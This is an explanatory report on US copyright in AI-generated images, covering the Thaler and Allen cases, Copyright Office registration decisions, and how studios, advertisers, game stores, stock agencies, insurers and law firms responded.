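Artists also found that they could not rely on the government's support. The Justice Department had opposed Thaler in January 2026, but later that year it took OpenAI's side against authors and news publishers, as Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* (2026) reports. The Department of Justice (2026) told the court that the country had a strong interest in the question because of its policy of AI dominance. The two positions are consistent, because refusing copyright to AI output does little harm to AI developers, while requiring them to license millions of works could be very expensive for them.

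### Would control over training help artists?

Doctorow would not want artists to win control over AI training even if they could. The media business is so concentrated, he argues, that most artists have to accept whatever contract a few large companies offer. If the courts or Congress gave artists a right to control training, the companies would soon demand that right in their contracts. They would sell it to AI developers, keep the money and use the resulting models to replace the artists. They could also require the developers to block any output that competed with their own products. He and Rebecca Giblin, his co-author on the book *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022), compare this to giving more lunch money to a bullied child, when the bullies will just take the extra money too.

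Doctorow's main example is Mitch Glazier, who heads the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record labels' trade body. When Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025, Glazier began his statement on the case by praising "partnerships" with AI companies. Doctorow takes this to mean that the companies want to be paid for AI and don't want to stop it. He also recalls that Glazier, as a congressional staffer, slipped a clause into a bill that took away musicians' power to reclaim their rights after 35 years. Congress repealed the clause after musicians protested.

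Events partly support his warning. Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the AI music company Udio in October 2025 and licensed its catalogue to the company. Warner Music made deals with Udio and another music generator, Suno, the next month. Artists' groups have continued to side with the labels. On 30 March 2026, four weeks after Doctorow's warning, the Artist Rights Alliance, Songwriters of North America and the Music Artists Coalition joined the RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), which backed music publishers suing Anthropic. The Authors Guild joined three publishers' associations in a similar brief (AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild, 2026).

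But the music deals also give grounds for disagreeing with him. Universal's and Warner's licences to Udio reportedly cover only artists who opt in, and in its announcement with Suno, Warner promised artists and songwriters "full control" over the use of their voices and compositions. If the labels keep to those terms, they have not simply taken the right. The announcements don't show how many artists refuse, or whether a new band can refuse and still get a contract.

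Individual writers also stand to receive money because they had copyrights to enforce. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. Keith Kupferschmid, the Copyright Alliance's chief executive, said this proved that AI companies could afford to pay for the works they use. The settlement is weaker evidence about training, because the payment was for pirated downloads and the judge had already found the training itself lawful.

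Doctorow's argument is strongest for people who depend on one large company, such as musicians signed to a label. It is weaker for staff artists, because their employer usually owns the copyright in what they draw from the start, so they would have no new right to lose. It is weakest for freelance illustrators, who often keep their copyrights and license each picture to a different client. A magazine might insist on training rights for the picture it commissions, but it can't easily demand them for the illustrator's older pictures, which are already online and are the ones developers have been copying.

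His own example of the musicians also shows that the law can give artists a right they can't sign away. Musicians can reclaim a copyright after 35 years whatever the original contract says, so the attempt to remove that right had to go through Congress. Congress could write a right to payment for AI training in the same way.

The Graphic Artists Guild had proposed a step in this direction in 2023, a collective licensing scheme under which AI companies would buy permission to use visual art in bulk and participating artists would share the fees. Paying artists directly would make it harder for a publisher or studio to keep the money. But the guild did not say that artists should be barred from assigning their share to someone else, and without that protection Doctorow's objection still applies. Some artists would also rather keep their work out of AI systems whatever the fee, and the guild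 itself says that copyright lets them refuse a licence. A scheme that let developers use everything for a fee would take that choice from them.

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed a draft bill declaring that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use. The same month, the Trump administration said it believed such training was lawful but that Congress should leave the question to the courts. It also suggested letting rights holders negotiate payment together without breaking competition law. The Copyright Alliance praised both proposals, although Blackburn's bill would settle by statute what the alliance has long said judges should decide. The administration's suggestion could help freelancers who want to bargain as a group. But rights holders include record labels and studios as well as artists, so the suggestion would not by itself change who gets the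 money.

Doctorow thinks artists should put their effort into labour law. He wants Congress to let unions in every industry bargain with all the employers in their industry at once, as the Hollywood unions still can. The Writers Guild of America used that power in its 2023 strike to win terms that let writers choose to use AI but stop studios from requiring it. This is a strong example for employees, but freelance illustrators would need a broader law. US labour law generally treats them as independent businesses, which risk breaking competition law if they agree on prices together.

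The Writers Guild has sought both remedies. In late October 2026, according to the news digest Copyhype (2026), it joined the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Musicians in asking the court in the OpenAI case to reject the company's fair use defence. The unions accused OpenAI of "appropriating the work of middle- and working-class people". Doctorow holds up the Guild as a model, but it is asking for control over training, which he tells artists not to seek.

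## How did companies that use AI images respond?

Companies that use AI images said very little when the Court refused the case in March 2026, and there is no sign that any large company changed its rules in response. Most of the reaction came from people who write for or advise these companies, such as trade journalists, marketing consultants and lawyers. This is not surprising, because the Copyright Office had been refusing to register purely AI-generated images for years, and companies with much to lose had already had time to adapt. How they adapted seems to depend largely on whether they need to stop others from copying their images.

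### Film and television

The most alarming account appeared the day after the order, on a website for filmmakers. In No Film School's *The Supreme Court Just Ruled on AI Art* (2026), the writer imagined a filmmaker who generates a lead character or a monster with AI. If the Copyright Office found too little human involvement, a rival studio could put the character in its own film, and the first filmmaker would have "zero legal standing" to sue. (The same article calls the denial "great news for filmmakers", without really explaining why.)

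The warning is accurate for an unaltered AI-generated design, but overstated for most film characters. By the time a monster reaches the cinema, writers have usually given it a name and a story, and actors or animators have given it a way of moving. Copyright can cover what those people contributed, so the rival could copy the monster's look from the generated picture but not the rest of the character. A studio would still hate that, because the look is mostly what sells posters and toys.

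The writer also guessed that Disney would probably be safe using its own AI on its own characters. That is a good guess, because anyone who copied a new AI picture of an existing character would also be copying the older, human-made design.

Netflix had a rule that dealt with much of this danger before the Supreme Court acted. Its 2025 guidance tells production partners that they may generally go ahead with generative AI if they can meet five conditions, which TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* lists:

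- The output does not copy identifiable features of material that the production does not own.
- The tool does not store the production's data or train on it.
- The production uses a secure business version of the tool where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and does not appear in what the production finally delivers.
- Nobody uses AI to replace performances or union-covered work without consent.

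A partner who can't confirm all five must ask Netflix first. According to Cartoon Brew, an animation news site, mood boards, concept sketches and background details such as signs may need little oversight, but main characters, fictional worlds and images critical to the story always need written approval. The guidance also covers outside vendors. These may include post-production subcontractors, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*.

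None of the five conditions mentions who would own the output. But a lack of copyright hardly matters for generated material that never reaches the finished film, and the images that need written approval are roughly the ones a rival would most want to copy. Netflix has other reasons to be careful with main characters, including the actors' union and the risk that another studio would sue, so the guidance does not prove that Netflix was worried about ownership.

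Other film and television companies were rewriting their contracts that spring. Loeb & Loeb's *AI in Content Creation* (2026), the law firm's summary of a roundtable at its AI summit, describes how legal departments decide when to say "yes" or "maybe" to AI tools. The companies' standard agreements assume that people create the work and that the company commissioning it then owns the copyright, but AI material doesn't fit that assumption. The companies were still adding wording to performers' contracts that gave them broad rights to alter a performance with AI. They seem to have been preparing to use more AI and treating ownership as one of several problems to manage.

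### Advertising and marketing

Advertisers had heard long before March 2026 that copyright doesn't protect AI-generated material. When the Copyright Office issued guidance on AI in 2023, the Content Marketing Institute, which publishes advice for marketers, told its readers that neither they nor their brand would own what a generator made. The advertising agency Huge published an article called *AI-Generated Material Isn’t Protected by Copyright*, whose full title adds that advertisers "shouldn't stress".

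The German advertising magazine W&V published *Warum KI niemals träumt* ("Why AI never dreams") on 9 March 2026 in response to the denial. Its author, Max Anzile, runs a marketing group that includes an AI agency. He found the outcome almost comforting because it tied creativity to human beings. He also wrote that the justices had given a terse legal reason, but they gave none. The article's picture is labelled "AI-generated", so the magazine was evidently willing to publish an image that it might not be able to protect by copyright.

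The case for not worrying about copyright is that an advertising picture seldom earns money by itself. It is used to sell something else, often for only a few weeks, so a competitor who copies a generic background from last month's banner gains little. *Decoding Copyright*, on the blog of the marketing software company HubSpot, adds that although a business can't sue over a purely AI-generated picture, nobody else can copyright it either.

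HubSpot's other, weaker reassurance is that most people will assume an AI image is protected and leave it alone, because only 11% believe they can always tell one from a photograph. That may well deter casual copying, but it won't help against a competitor who asks how the company made the picture.

In June 2026, the websites of at least two American local newspapers, the Montana Standard and Nebraska's Star-Herald, carried *The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned* (Webber, 2026), an article that told marketers the rule was good news. The Star-Herald labels it "provided content", meaning that someone outside the newsroom supplied it. The page's data also includes the name of Page One Power, an agency that gets its clients mentioned and linked on other websites. The article recommends one image library, StockCake. It does not disclose who, if anyone, paid for it, but it is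 best read as promotion.

Webber argued that a business using a typical image generator can't own the picture and can't be sure that the developer trained the system lawfully. In the version that the Montana Standard published, he presented libraries of public-domain images as the way around both problems. He wrote that no creator can later make a claim on such an image, and compared it to a house with a clean title.

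StockCake's pictures are themselves AI-generated, so the training question applies to them as much as to any other AI picture. TorrentFreak's *AI Startup Launches Ever-Expanding Library of Free Stock Photos and Music* (2024) described the site as a collection of more than a million pre-generated images, run by an AI company called Imaginary Machines. A library that gives up its own rights in an image also can't give up the rights of an artist whose character the image resembles.

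Companies that use StockCake pictures also still have an ownership problem, because a competitor can download the same file. Clean title to a house is valuable because the buyer can keep other people out, and a StockCake user has no such right over a picture.

A better argument than Webber's is that many marketing images are too short-lived to need an owner. This is true of a social media post or the picture at the top of a blog article, but not of a mascot or package design that a company expects customers to recognise for ten years, although trademark law may help there. The warning in No Film School and the relaxed advice to marketers are compatible because they concern images used for very different lengths of time. However, even an advertisement that runs for only two weeks can infringe someone else's copyright, and the advertiser can be sued for it.

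Companies that film and edit commercials face the problem in their contracts, which typically promise that everything delivered is a work made for hire and that the client therefore owns the copyright. Denise Gilmartin, who handles business affairs for AICP, a trade association of such companies, advised members after a webinar in August 2026 to leave AI-generated content out of that promise. If the standard wording still needed changing five months after the denial, and more than three years after the Copyright Office's guidance, many companies had probably been promising copyright that did not exist.

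Gilmartin was also concerned about infringement. A prompt that asks for something like an Andy Warhol print is riskier than one that names no artist, so she recommended keeping a record of every prompt to show what the company did and did not ask for. But she did not think clients should routinely receive the prompts, which she regarded as part of a company's "secret sauce". Some clients want them, however. Frankfurt Kurnit's *AI IP Challenges Contract Solutions* reproduces an influencer's contract that requires the client's written approval for each use of AI, as well as records of the prompts, the output and how the influencer selected and arranged it. A client that wants to claim copyright later has good reason to ask for these records, but a producer may reasonably refuse if it regards its prompts as a trade secret.

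### Games, books and comics

When the Supreme Court refused the case, games companies were already arguing about whether to tell players about AI art. Since early 2024, Valve, which runs Steam, the largest store for PC games, has asked developers to disclose their use of AI. It rewrote its disclosure form in January 2026, about six weeks before the denial. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules for how developers must disclose AI* reports that developers no longer need to mention tools such as coding assistants. They must still declare AI content that players encounter. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes the form, which covers artwork, sound, narrative and translation, as well as the game's store page.

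Valve's *Steamworks Documentation* also has developers promise that their games contain no illegal or infringing content, and Valve checks AI material against that promise just as it checks other material. Valve has reason to focus on infringement rather than on whether the developer has copyright in the art, because it could be drawn into a lawsuit over a game that contains someone else's character but loses little if a third party copies a developer's unprotected background.

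The developer may care more, and disclosure slightly increases the risk because would-be copiers can see which games contain AI content. But disclosure doesn't necessarily identify which pictures are AI-generated, and a person may have reworked them.

AI art has become common on Steam under this rule. Slashdot's *Valve Has 'Significantly' Rewritten Steam's Rules For How Developers Must Disclose AI* (2026) cites an analysis that counted nearly 8,000 games with AI disclosures from the first half of 2025, against about 1,000 in all of 2024. Since 8,000 would be most of the games Steam released in those months, the figure probably includes every game with a disclosure then in the store. Even so, thousands of developers published games with AI content despite the rule. Many of them are presumably small studios that could not have afforded an artist and would not have sued anyone for copying their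 images anyway.

Tim Sweeney, head of Epic Games, which runs a rival store, argued that such disclosures make no sense, according to 80 Level's *Steam Has Clarified Its Rules on the Use of AI*. It is unclear whether he, Valve or any other large games company commented on the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case.

In the book trade, the reaction seems to have come from small outlets. In *Supreme Court Won't Hear AI Copyright Case*, a 3 March post on a small blog about AI tools for authors, Paige (2026) wrote that the decision affected anyone who used AI for covers or marketing graphics, though probably not in the way the headlines suggested. That view is sensible for a novelist, because a stranger may be able to reuse a purely AI-generated cover picture, but the novel itself keeps its copyright.

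A comics publisher has far more at stake, because pictures are much of what it sells. Publishers had already seen the Copyright Office refuse to protect the AI-generated images in Kashtanova's comic. It is unclear whether any large book or comics publisher changed its policy after the Supreme Court refused the Thaler case.

### Stock-image agencies

Agencies that license ready-made pictures have the most direct interest in the copyright question, because they sell permission to use pictures. Getty Images banned AI-generated uploads in 2022, before any court had ruled in Thaler's case. Cut The SaaS's *Can AI-Powered Image Generators Unlock Your Brand's Creative Potential?* quotes Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, as saying that there were open questions about "who owns the copyright to that material" and about the rights in the pictures used to create it. He did not want to expose customers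 to that risk.

Getty also used its caution as a selling point. *Navigating the Risks of AI‑Generated Images in Stock Photo Libraries*, an article from Getty's iStock brand, says that Shutterstock had offered AI images containing Lego figures, SpongeBob and a glowing Apple logo. Shutterstock reportedly made customers acknowledge that it had not checked those images for other people's rights. This is a competitor's account, and it describes the situation when the article was first published.

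Other agencies accept AI images and limit what they promise about them. The contracts differ in their details:

- Adobe's *Stock Additional Terms* (2023) separated pictures that a customer makes with Adobe's own generator, Firefly, from library pictures labelled "Generated with AI". The labelled pictures fell outside the indemnity for Firefly output, meaning Adobe's promise to cover certain legal claims. The wording suggests that they could still qualify for the ordinary indemnity on stock pictures if the customer had paid for them.
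- Freepik's *AI content and copyright* allows commercial use but warns that the company cannot guarantee copyright ownership everywhere. The customer is responsible for making sure that the output doesn't infringe anyone's rights.
- Large business customers get more. Freepik offers them an indemnity, but not if they used prompts that they knew to be infringing, or created the problem by altering the picture.
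- Magnific's *AI, stock content and copyright* excludes AI-generated content from the platform's standard legal protection. Freepik bought Magnific in 2024, so their similar caution should not count as two independent judgements.

These terms mostly address the risk that a customer gets sued, and only Freepik's warning concerns ownership. A business that licenses an ordinary stock photograph is used to not owning it and usually knows that competitors can license it too, so it loses less from the lack of copyright than a business that commissioned a picture for itself. The stock agency loses more than its customers, because anyone can copy a picture without copyright without asking the agency's permission.

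### Do insurers refuse to cover AI-generated images?

No Film School's writer also claimed that major insurers were starting to exclude AI-generated content. He wrote that a producer who couldn't prove human authorship would therefore go without insurance, and often without distribution. He gave no source. Insurers' documents support his claim that exclusions exist, but not his explanation of how they work.

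The Insurance Services Office, part of Verisk, writes standard forms that many American insurers use. Its *Exclusion* (2025) is a one-page addition to the general liability policies that ordinary businesses buy. It removes cover for "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. According to the law firm Reed Smith, advertising injury can include a claim that a business infringed someone's copyright in its advertising. Two related forms apply to bodily injury and property damage, and one of them also applies to advertising injury.

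All three forms are optional and are dated January 2026, so they were ready before the Supreme Court denied Thaler's petition. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reported that Verisk expected insurers to adopt them quickly. By July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). But Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers might charge extra for the risk instead, since a policy with a broad AI exclusion is harder to sell.

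This exclusion applies when the injury arose out of generative AI, whether or not a human authored part of the image. The form defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content. An advertiser could spend weeks repainting an AI image, own the copyright in every change, and still lose cover if the part that came from the generator infringed someone's work. A business does not lose cover under the form merely because its picture is in the public domain.

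Film producers mainly rely on a different policy, errors and omissions (E&O) insurance. Broadcasters and distributors often require it, according to Tokio Marine HCC's *From script to screen* (2025), written by an underwriter of such policies. This supports No Film School's point about distribution. E&O insurance covers claims that a production defamed someone, invaded their privacy or infringed their rights. Even a weak claim can be expensive. One documentary producer had a good fair use defence against a photographer and still ran up more than $75,000 in legal costs. The underwriter does not mention any exclusion for AI.

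The insurer Berkley's AI exclusion is the closest match to the claim in No Film School. Berkley introduced it in 2025 for several kinds of policy, including E&O, and Insurance Journal calls it absolute. It extends to creating or distributing content with AI, though it is unclear whether Berkley applies it to films. Two weeks after the denial, Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook Episode 53* (2026) warned businesses that AI exclusions were becoming more common and were sometimes extremely broad, but added that buyers could negotiate them.

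People who sell film insurance sounded undecided. In May 2026 Marc Idelson, whose agency specialises in entertainment, told Insurance Journal (2026) that the industry did not yet understand its exposure to copyright claims over AI films. Gallagher's *Blurring the Lines of Creativity*, from a large insurance broker, describes one common view, that AI is another tool and that producers should make the same legal checks as before. But the broker points out that people accused of copying can normally answer that they never saw the other work, and that this new technology makes that defence harder for a producer whose generator may have trained on it. Gilmartin thought that E&O insurance should, in theory, cover an accidental infringement whether a person or AI made the picture, but called AI cover "largely untested".

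The unsourced claim therefore confuses the risk of being sued with the risk of being copied. The policies it seems to refer to pay when someone sues the producer, and they would not normally compensate a producer whose unprotected monster appeared in a rival's film. Some specialist policies help businesses enforce their own rights, as Reed Smith notes. An insurer selling one would have good reason to ask whether a person made the picture. For a producer with an ordinary E&O policy, the bigger concerns are what the generator may have copied and whether the policy contains an AI exclusion.

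### What law firms advised

Law firms responded faster and at greater length than the companies they advise, and their advice mostly agreed. Reed Smith told businesses to plan for human creative choices at each stage of a project, record those choices, and tell the Copyright Office accurately which parts came from AI. The intellectual property firm Sterne Kessler also recommended documenting creative contributions. Morgan Lewis further advised companies to name a human author in their copyright applications and set internal rules on ownership and record-keeping. Hicks Johnson's *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI’s Authorship Question* told companies to account for the human authorship rule in their licences and terms of service.

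Little of this was new, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *AI in Marketing and Creative* (2025) had already warned marketing directors about an "ownership mirage" in October 2025. Brands used to own a design because they had paid the designer and got a signature, and AI had upset that arrangement. In September 2026, Venable's *AI for Marketing and Brands* (2026) still presented copyright in AI images to marketers as a central question.

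The law firms agree on what a cautious company should do, but their notices provide very little evidence of what companies did. Firms publish these notices partly to find clients, and Morgan Lewis ended its notice by offering to review contracts and policies. None of the notices reports how many clients keep such records or have hired illustrators because of the rule. The Netflix guidance, the Steam form and the stock agencies' terms are better evidence of practice, but they predate the denial or give no sign of having changed because of it.

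Keeping records, as companies were advised to do, can also work against them. A folder of prompts can help a company show that it never asked for a copy of someone's work, but it may also show that nobody did anything except write prompts. Hundreds of prompts did not help Kashtanova or Allen claim copyright in their images. Sketches and saved versions that show what a person changed are likely to be more useful to a company that wants to own the picture.

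## How much human work makes an AI-assisted image copyrightable?

US copyright does not depend on effort, so the time someone spends on a picture is a poor guide to whether the Copyright Office will register it. Allen estimated in *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* (2024) that he spent more than 114 hours prompting and reviewing pictures to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which the Office refused to register. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, spent about ten minutes altering an AI-generated picture of a face, according to Patry's *Cheese and AI* (2025), and the Office registered the result.

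The Copyright Office asks which parts of a picture's expression came from a person. Copyright protects expression, which is the particular way someone carries out an idea, but not the idea itself. Anyone may draw a cat in a dressing gown but may not copy another artist's drawing of one. Most disputes over AI-assisted pictures are about whether the user contributed expression or only ideas.

### Why the Copyright Office says prompts are not enough

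The U.S. Copyright Office explained its tests in its 29 January 2025 report on AI. About half of the comments it received dealt with copyrightability, and the vast majority agreed that copyright does not cover purely AI-generated material. Commenters disagreed about pictures to which a person had contributed something.

The Office treats a prompt as a description of what the user wants, saying that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*). It accepts that a very detailed prompt could contain expression, but says the expression in the picture is not the user's because the user does not control how the system turns the words into a picture. The system may add things the user didn't ask for or leave out things they did, and the same prompt can give a different picture each time.

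One of the report's examples is a generated picture of a cat smoking a pipe. According to Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works*, the prompt did not specify the cat's breed, colouring, size or pose, or what it wore under its robe. The AI system supplied those details.

People who use image generators often answer that they revise their prompts. The Copyright Office compares this to "re-rolling" the dice, in a passage that the National Law Review reprints. Each revision gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over them, and choosing one shows only that the user accepted what the system produced. The comparison is a little unfair because, unlike rolling dice, prompting is a skill that people can improve. But even a skilled prompter may have decided very little about the particular picture that comes out.

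The National Law Review objects that many artists work by adopting accidents, including Jackson Pollock, who dripped and threw paint onto canvas. The Office had already addressed this objection by contrasting Pollock's method with prompting, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Copyright Office Says AI-Generated Works Based on Text Prompts Are Not Protected* reports. Pollock could not predict where every drop would land, but he chose the colours and the number of layers, and moved the paint with his own body. He could also look at one layer and decide what to put on top of it, which someone who gets an entirely new picture from each prompt cannot do.

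That reply depends on how the tool works, and the Office limited its conclusion to "current generally available technology". LexBlog also describes the report's finding as being about what prompts can do now. A generator that changed only what the user asked it to change would considerably weaken the Office's reasoning.

Someone who does more than write prompts can obtain copyright in part of a picture in any of three ways:

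- The person's own work remains visible in the output, as when an artist uploads a drawing and the generator colours it. Copyright still covers the drawing where it shows.
- The person selects and arranges AI-generated material creatively, for example by laying out pictures in a comic. Copyright covers the selection and arrangement but not the individual pictures.
- The person changes the output creatively, for example by painting over part of it. Copyright covers the changes.

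The Office also says that using AI to assist a person's creativity, rather than replace it, does not affect copyright. A photographer who uses an AI tool to remove dust from a picture should not lose copyright in it.

The Copyright Office sets no required percentage of human work and decides each case separately. Ladhani (2026), in *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, argues that this leaves applicants too uncertain. The paper proposes that examiners ask, in order, what the person contributed, how much control that contribution gave them over the image, and whether it is visible in the result. This would make decisions easier to follow, but examiners would still have to judge how much control is enough.

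### What the Office registered and refused

Kris Kashtanova applied to register the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* on 15 September 2022 without mentioning that Midjourney had generated the pictures. The US Copyright Office registered the whole comic, then learned about Midjourney from press coverage. In February 2023 it cancelled the certificate and issued a narrower one. The replacement, as Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Zarya of the Dawn”* quotes it, covers Kashtanova's text and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of that text with the AI artwork. It excludes the pictures.

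The Office had compared some of Kashtanova's prompts with the results. U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's main brief against Allen, describes one prompt that asked for an elderly holographic woman called Raya inside a Star Trek spaceship. The resulting picture had a generic science-fiction setting and a woman who did not look elderly. The Office accepted that Kashtanova's edits to individual pictures could count as authorship, and the new certificate did not exclude them.

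Kashtanova's next application was for *Rose Enigma*. According to Center for Art Law's *Rose Enigma* (2023), Kashtanova fed hand-drawn art into the image generator Stable Diffusion, with a prompt asking for a photorealistic young cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. Kashtanova's lawyers at Morrison Foerster argued in *Artist Seeks Copyright of AI Artwork That Uses Own Drawing* that the generator was an "assisting instrument" that carried out the artist's own mental conception. That argument could have supported a claim to the whole picture.

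The Office granted much less: the registration, as quoted by Ladhani, covers only "unaltered human pictorial authorship that is clearly perceptible" and separable from the rest. Kashtanova can therefore claim the drawing where it shows through, but not what Stable Diffusion added to make it look like a photograph. The drawing was protected by copyright from the moment Kashtanova made it, so the registration mainly confirms that an artist doesn't lose those rights by putting a drawing through a generator.

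An artist cannot claim copyright in an AI-assisted image if their own work can't be distinguished in it. Ankit Sahni gave an AI painting app one of his photographs and told it to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026) reports that the Copyright Office's Review Board refused to register the picture, *Suryast*, in December 2023 because it could not separate Sahni's contribution from the app's. Sahni still has whatever copyright he had in the original photograph.

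Keirsey began *A Single Piece of American Cheese* with an image generated from a prompt, not with a drawing or photograph. He then used inpainting, which lets the user mark one area and generate new content there while the rest stays the same. He made roughly 35 such edits, according to PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025). Invoke (2025) says it claimed copyright in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, but not in any individual part.

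The Office refused to register the image in August 2024, then registered it on 30 January 2025, the day after publishing its report. Harvard Law School's *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) explains that the Office registered the image as a compilation. A compilation is a work whose originality lies in how someone has chosen and put together material, even if none of the material is their own.

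The registration is neither a landmark ruling nor a precedent, because it does not bind a court or even oblige the Office to approve a similar picture. Invoke, which sells the software that Keirsey used, called it a "landmark ruling" and a new precedent. Patry remarked that someone comparing the original with the altered version might see little difference. Still, Invoke had recorded every step of the work, which helped persuade the Office.

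Keirsey succeeded because he decided where to change the picture and which of several results to keep. Ladhani attributes his success to editing the picture by hand, and thinks Keirsey would probably have failed if he had told the AI system to make the changes. But by Invoke's own account, the AI system generated every inpainted part. If Keirsey's choices were enough, prompting is closer to authorship than the Office's report suggests.

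Allen applied to register all of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. He filed six days after Kashtanova and did not mention AI either, but the picture's prize at the Colorado State Fair had made it famous. The examiner said Allen had added "new creative authorship" to the Midjourney image and offered to consider registering only what he had added. Allen declined, and the Office refused the application in December 2022, June 2023 and finally September 2023.

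Allen's additions were mostly edits in Photoshop. At an earlier stage, the Office had found them creative enough to register, according to a letter that his complaint quotes. The Review Board left the question open in its final decision, and the government now says he "likely could have successfully registered" the picture if he had excluded the AI-generated part. Allen didn't want such a registration, which would have protected his retouching but not the Midjourney image.

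None of these pictures shows how much a person must change AI output to own the changes. The closest evidence comes from a novel that Elisa Shupe wrote with ChatGPT. Her lawyer said she had adjusted almost every line, yet in April 2024 the Office registered only her selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI text. The Fashion Law points out that someone might be free to reuse the sentences in a different order. Rewriting sentences sounds like the kind of creative change that the Office accepted in its report nine months later, so either Shupe got too little protection or the Office expects more rewriting than its report implies.

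### Allen's case against the Copyright Office

Allen sued in the federal court in Colorado on 26 September 2024. He says he began with the idea of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets singing opera in a grand theatre, in front of a large round window. He wrote a prompt, and Midjourney returned four pictures. He studied which parts of his instructions had worked, rewrote the prompt, and emphasised what was missing. He did this at least 624 times before he was "somewhat satisfied". He then enlarged the picture and edited it in Photoshop.

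His figure of 114 hours is an estimate that assumes Midjourney took one minute to generate each set of pictures and he took ten to review it. In his complaint he compared himself to a film director giving a cameraman repeated instructions, and noted that the world record for takes of a single scene with dialogue is 148. The comparison partly weakens his case, because he added that a director would probably replace a cameraman who kept failing to follow instructions, and his own account largely describes Midjourney not producing what he asked for.

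Allen asked the judge on 25 August 2025 to decide the case without a trial. He relied on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the 1884 decision about a photograph of Oscar Wilde, to argue that an author may use a machine to make a picture. He said the law requires only a spark of creativity, and that the Office was policing artists' methods. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* describes his objection to the rule that a human must execute the "traditional elements of authorship". In Allen's view, the Office had turned a 1965 remark by its head into a legal requirement.

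He also argued that artists may adopt accidents as their own. A federal appeals court suggested in 1951 that if a clap of thunder startled an engraver and changed his line, he could keep the change and copyright it.

The government replied on 16 January 2026, agreeing that authors may use machines and leave the physical work to others. A man who told a printing firm exactly how to combine his maps could be the author of the result, because the printer only carried out his instructions. But a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of it, and a builder who gave draughtsmen a thumbnail sketch was not an author of the floor plans. The government compared Allen to the woman and the builder, because he had supplied ideas and approved a result. It said the startled engraver's case was different because he had made the line he kept with his own hand.

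Midjourney's own instructions for users were the government's best evidence about the software. In them, Midjourney warned that "anything you leave out will be randomized" and that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The instructions also included twelve pictures generated from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All twelve were green ceramic owl-shaped jugs, but they differed in their exact shape, shade and eyes.

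The cases about the programmers and the builder fit Allen's case less well than the government suggests. In both, other people had written the code or drawn the plans, so a ruling against the client still left a human author, whereas a ruling against Allen would leave the Midjourney image with none. Those courts never had to consider a work to which only one person had contributed, though this doesn't make Allen the author.

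Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting Allen on 3 September 2025. He runs the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Its post *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination, and arrangement* (2025) criticised the Office for treating ordinary prompts and inpainting prompts differently, and argued that the test should be whether someone has made a minimally creative selection or arrangement "through whatever means".

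This is probably Allen's best argument, since Keirsey also used prompts and chose among results. But Keirsey combined parts he had chosen separately, while Allen chose one complete picture out of many. Copyright protects an editor's selection of poems for an anthology, but not a reader's choice of a favourite poem. Allen seems to have seen the difficulty, since he conceded to the court that choosing a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. His case would be stronger if he could show that his prompts fixed where things went in the picture.

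Allen may not be able to show it, because he never gave the Office his prompts. He said that revealing them could be like explaining a magic trick, and described only in general terms what they covered, such as the subject, tone, colours and composition. His complaint is far more specific about the dresses, the helmets and the window, but the judge can normally consider only the evidence the Office had. The same rule stopped Thaler from claiming authorship for himself. Allen's complaint mentions exceptions to the rule, but they are a poor fit for evidence that an applicant chose to withhold.

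Allen could also lose without the judge deciding much about prompts. The Office refused to register his picture because he would not exclude any of the AI-generated material from his claim, which it requires whenever a work contains more than a trivial amount. To overcome that refusal, he must be the author of nearly everything in the Midjourney image. A judge might accept that prompts can sometimes amount to authorship and still conclude that Allen's did not make him the author of nearly all of it. The government also says that even if Allen wins, the court can only tell the Office to reconsider and cannot order it to register the picture.

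The two sides also disagree about how much the judge should defer to the Copyright Office. Allen cites a 2024 Supreme Court decision requiring courts to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. The government accepts this for the meaning of "author" but says the judge should defer to the Office on factual questions such as how Midjourney worked. If the government is right, Allen's chances depend on persuading the judge that the Office used the wrong legal test.

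McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* reported that both sides had finished their written arguments and that a ruling was expected in the second or third quarter of 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) said the case might provide guidance, but it was still pending on 28 May. It is unclear whether Judge William Martinez has ruled since.

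### Is a prompt like a camera?

Allen is right that a photographer doesn't have to control everything, since even a casual snapshot has copyright. The person who took it may have decided little more than where to point the camera and when to press the button. Allen's 624 rounds of prompting look like a lot of decision-making by comparison.

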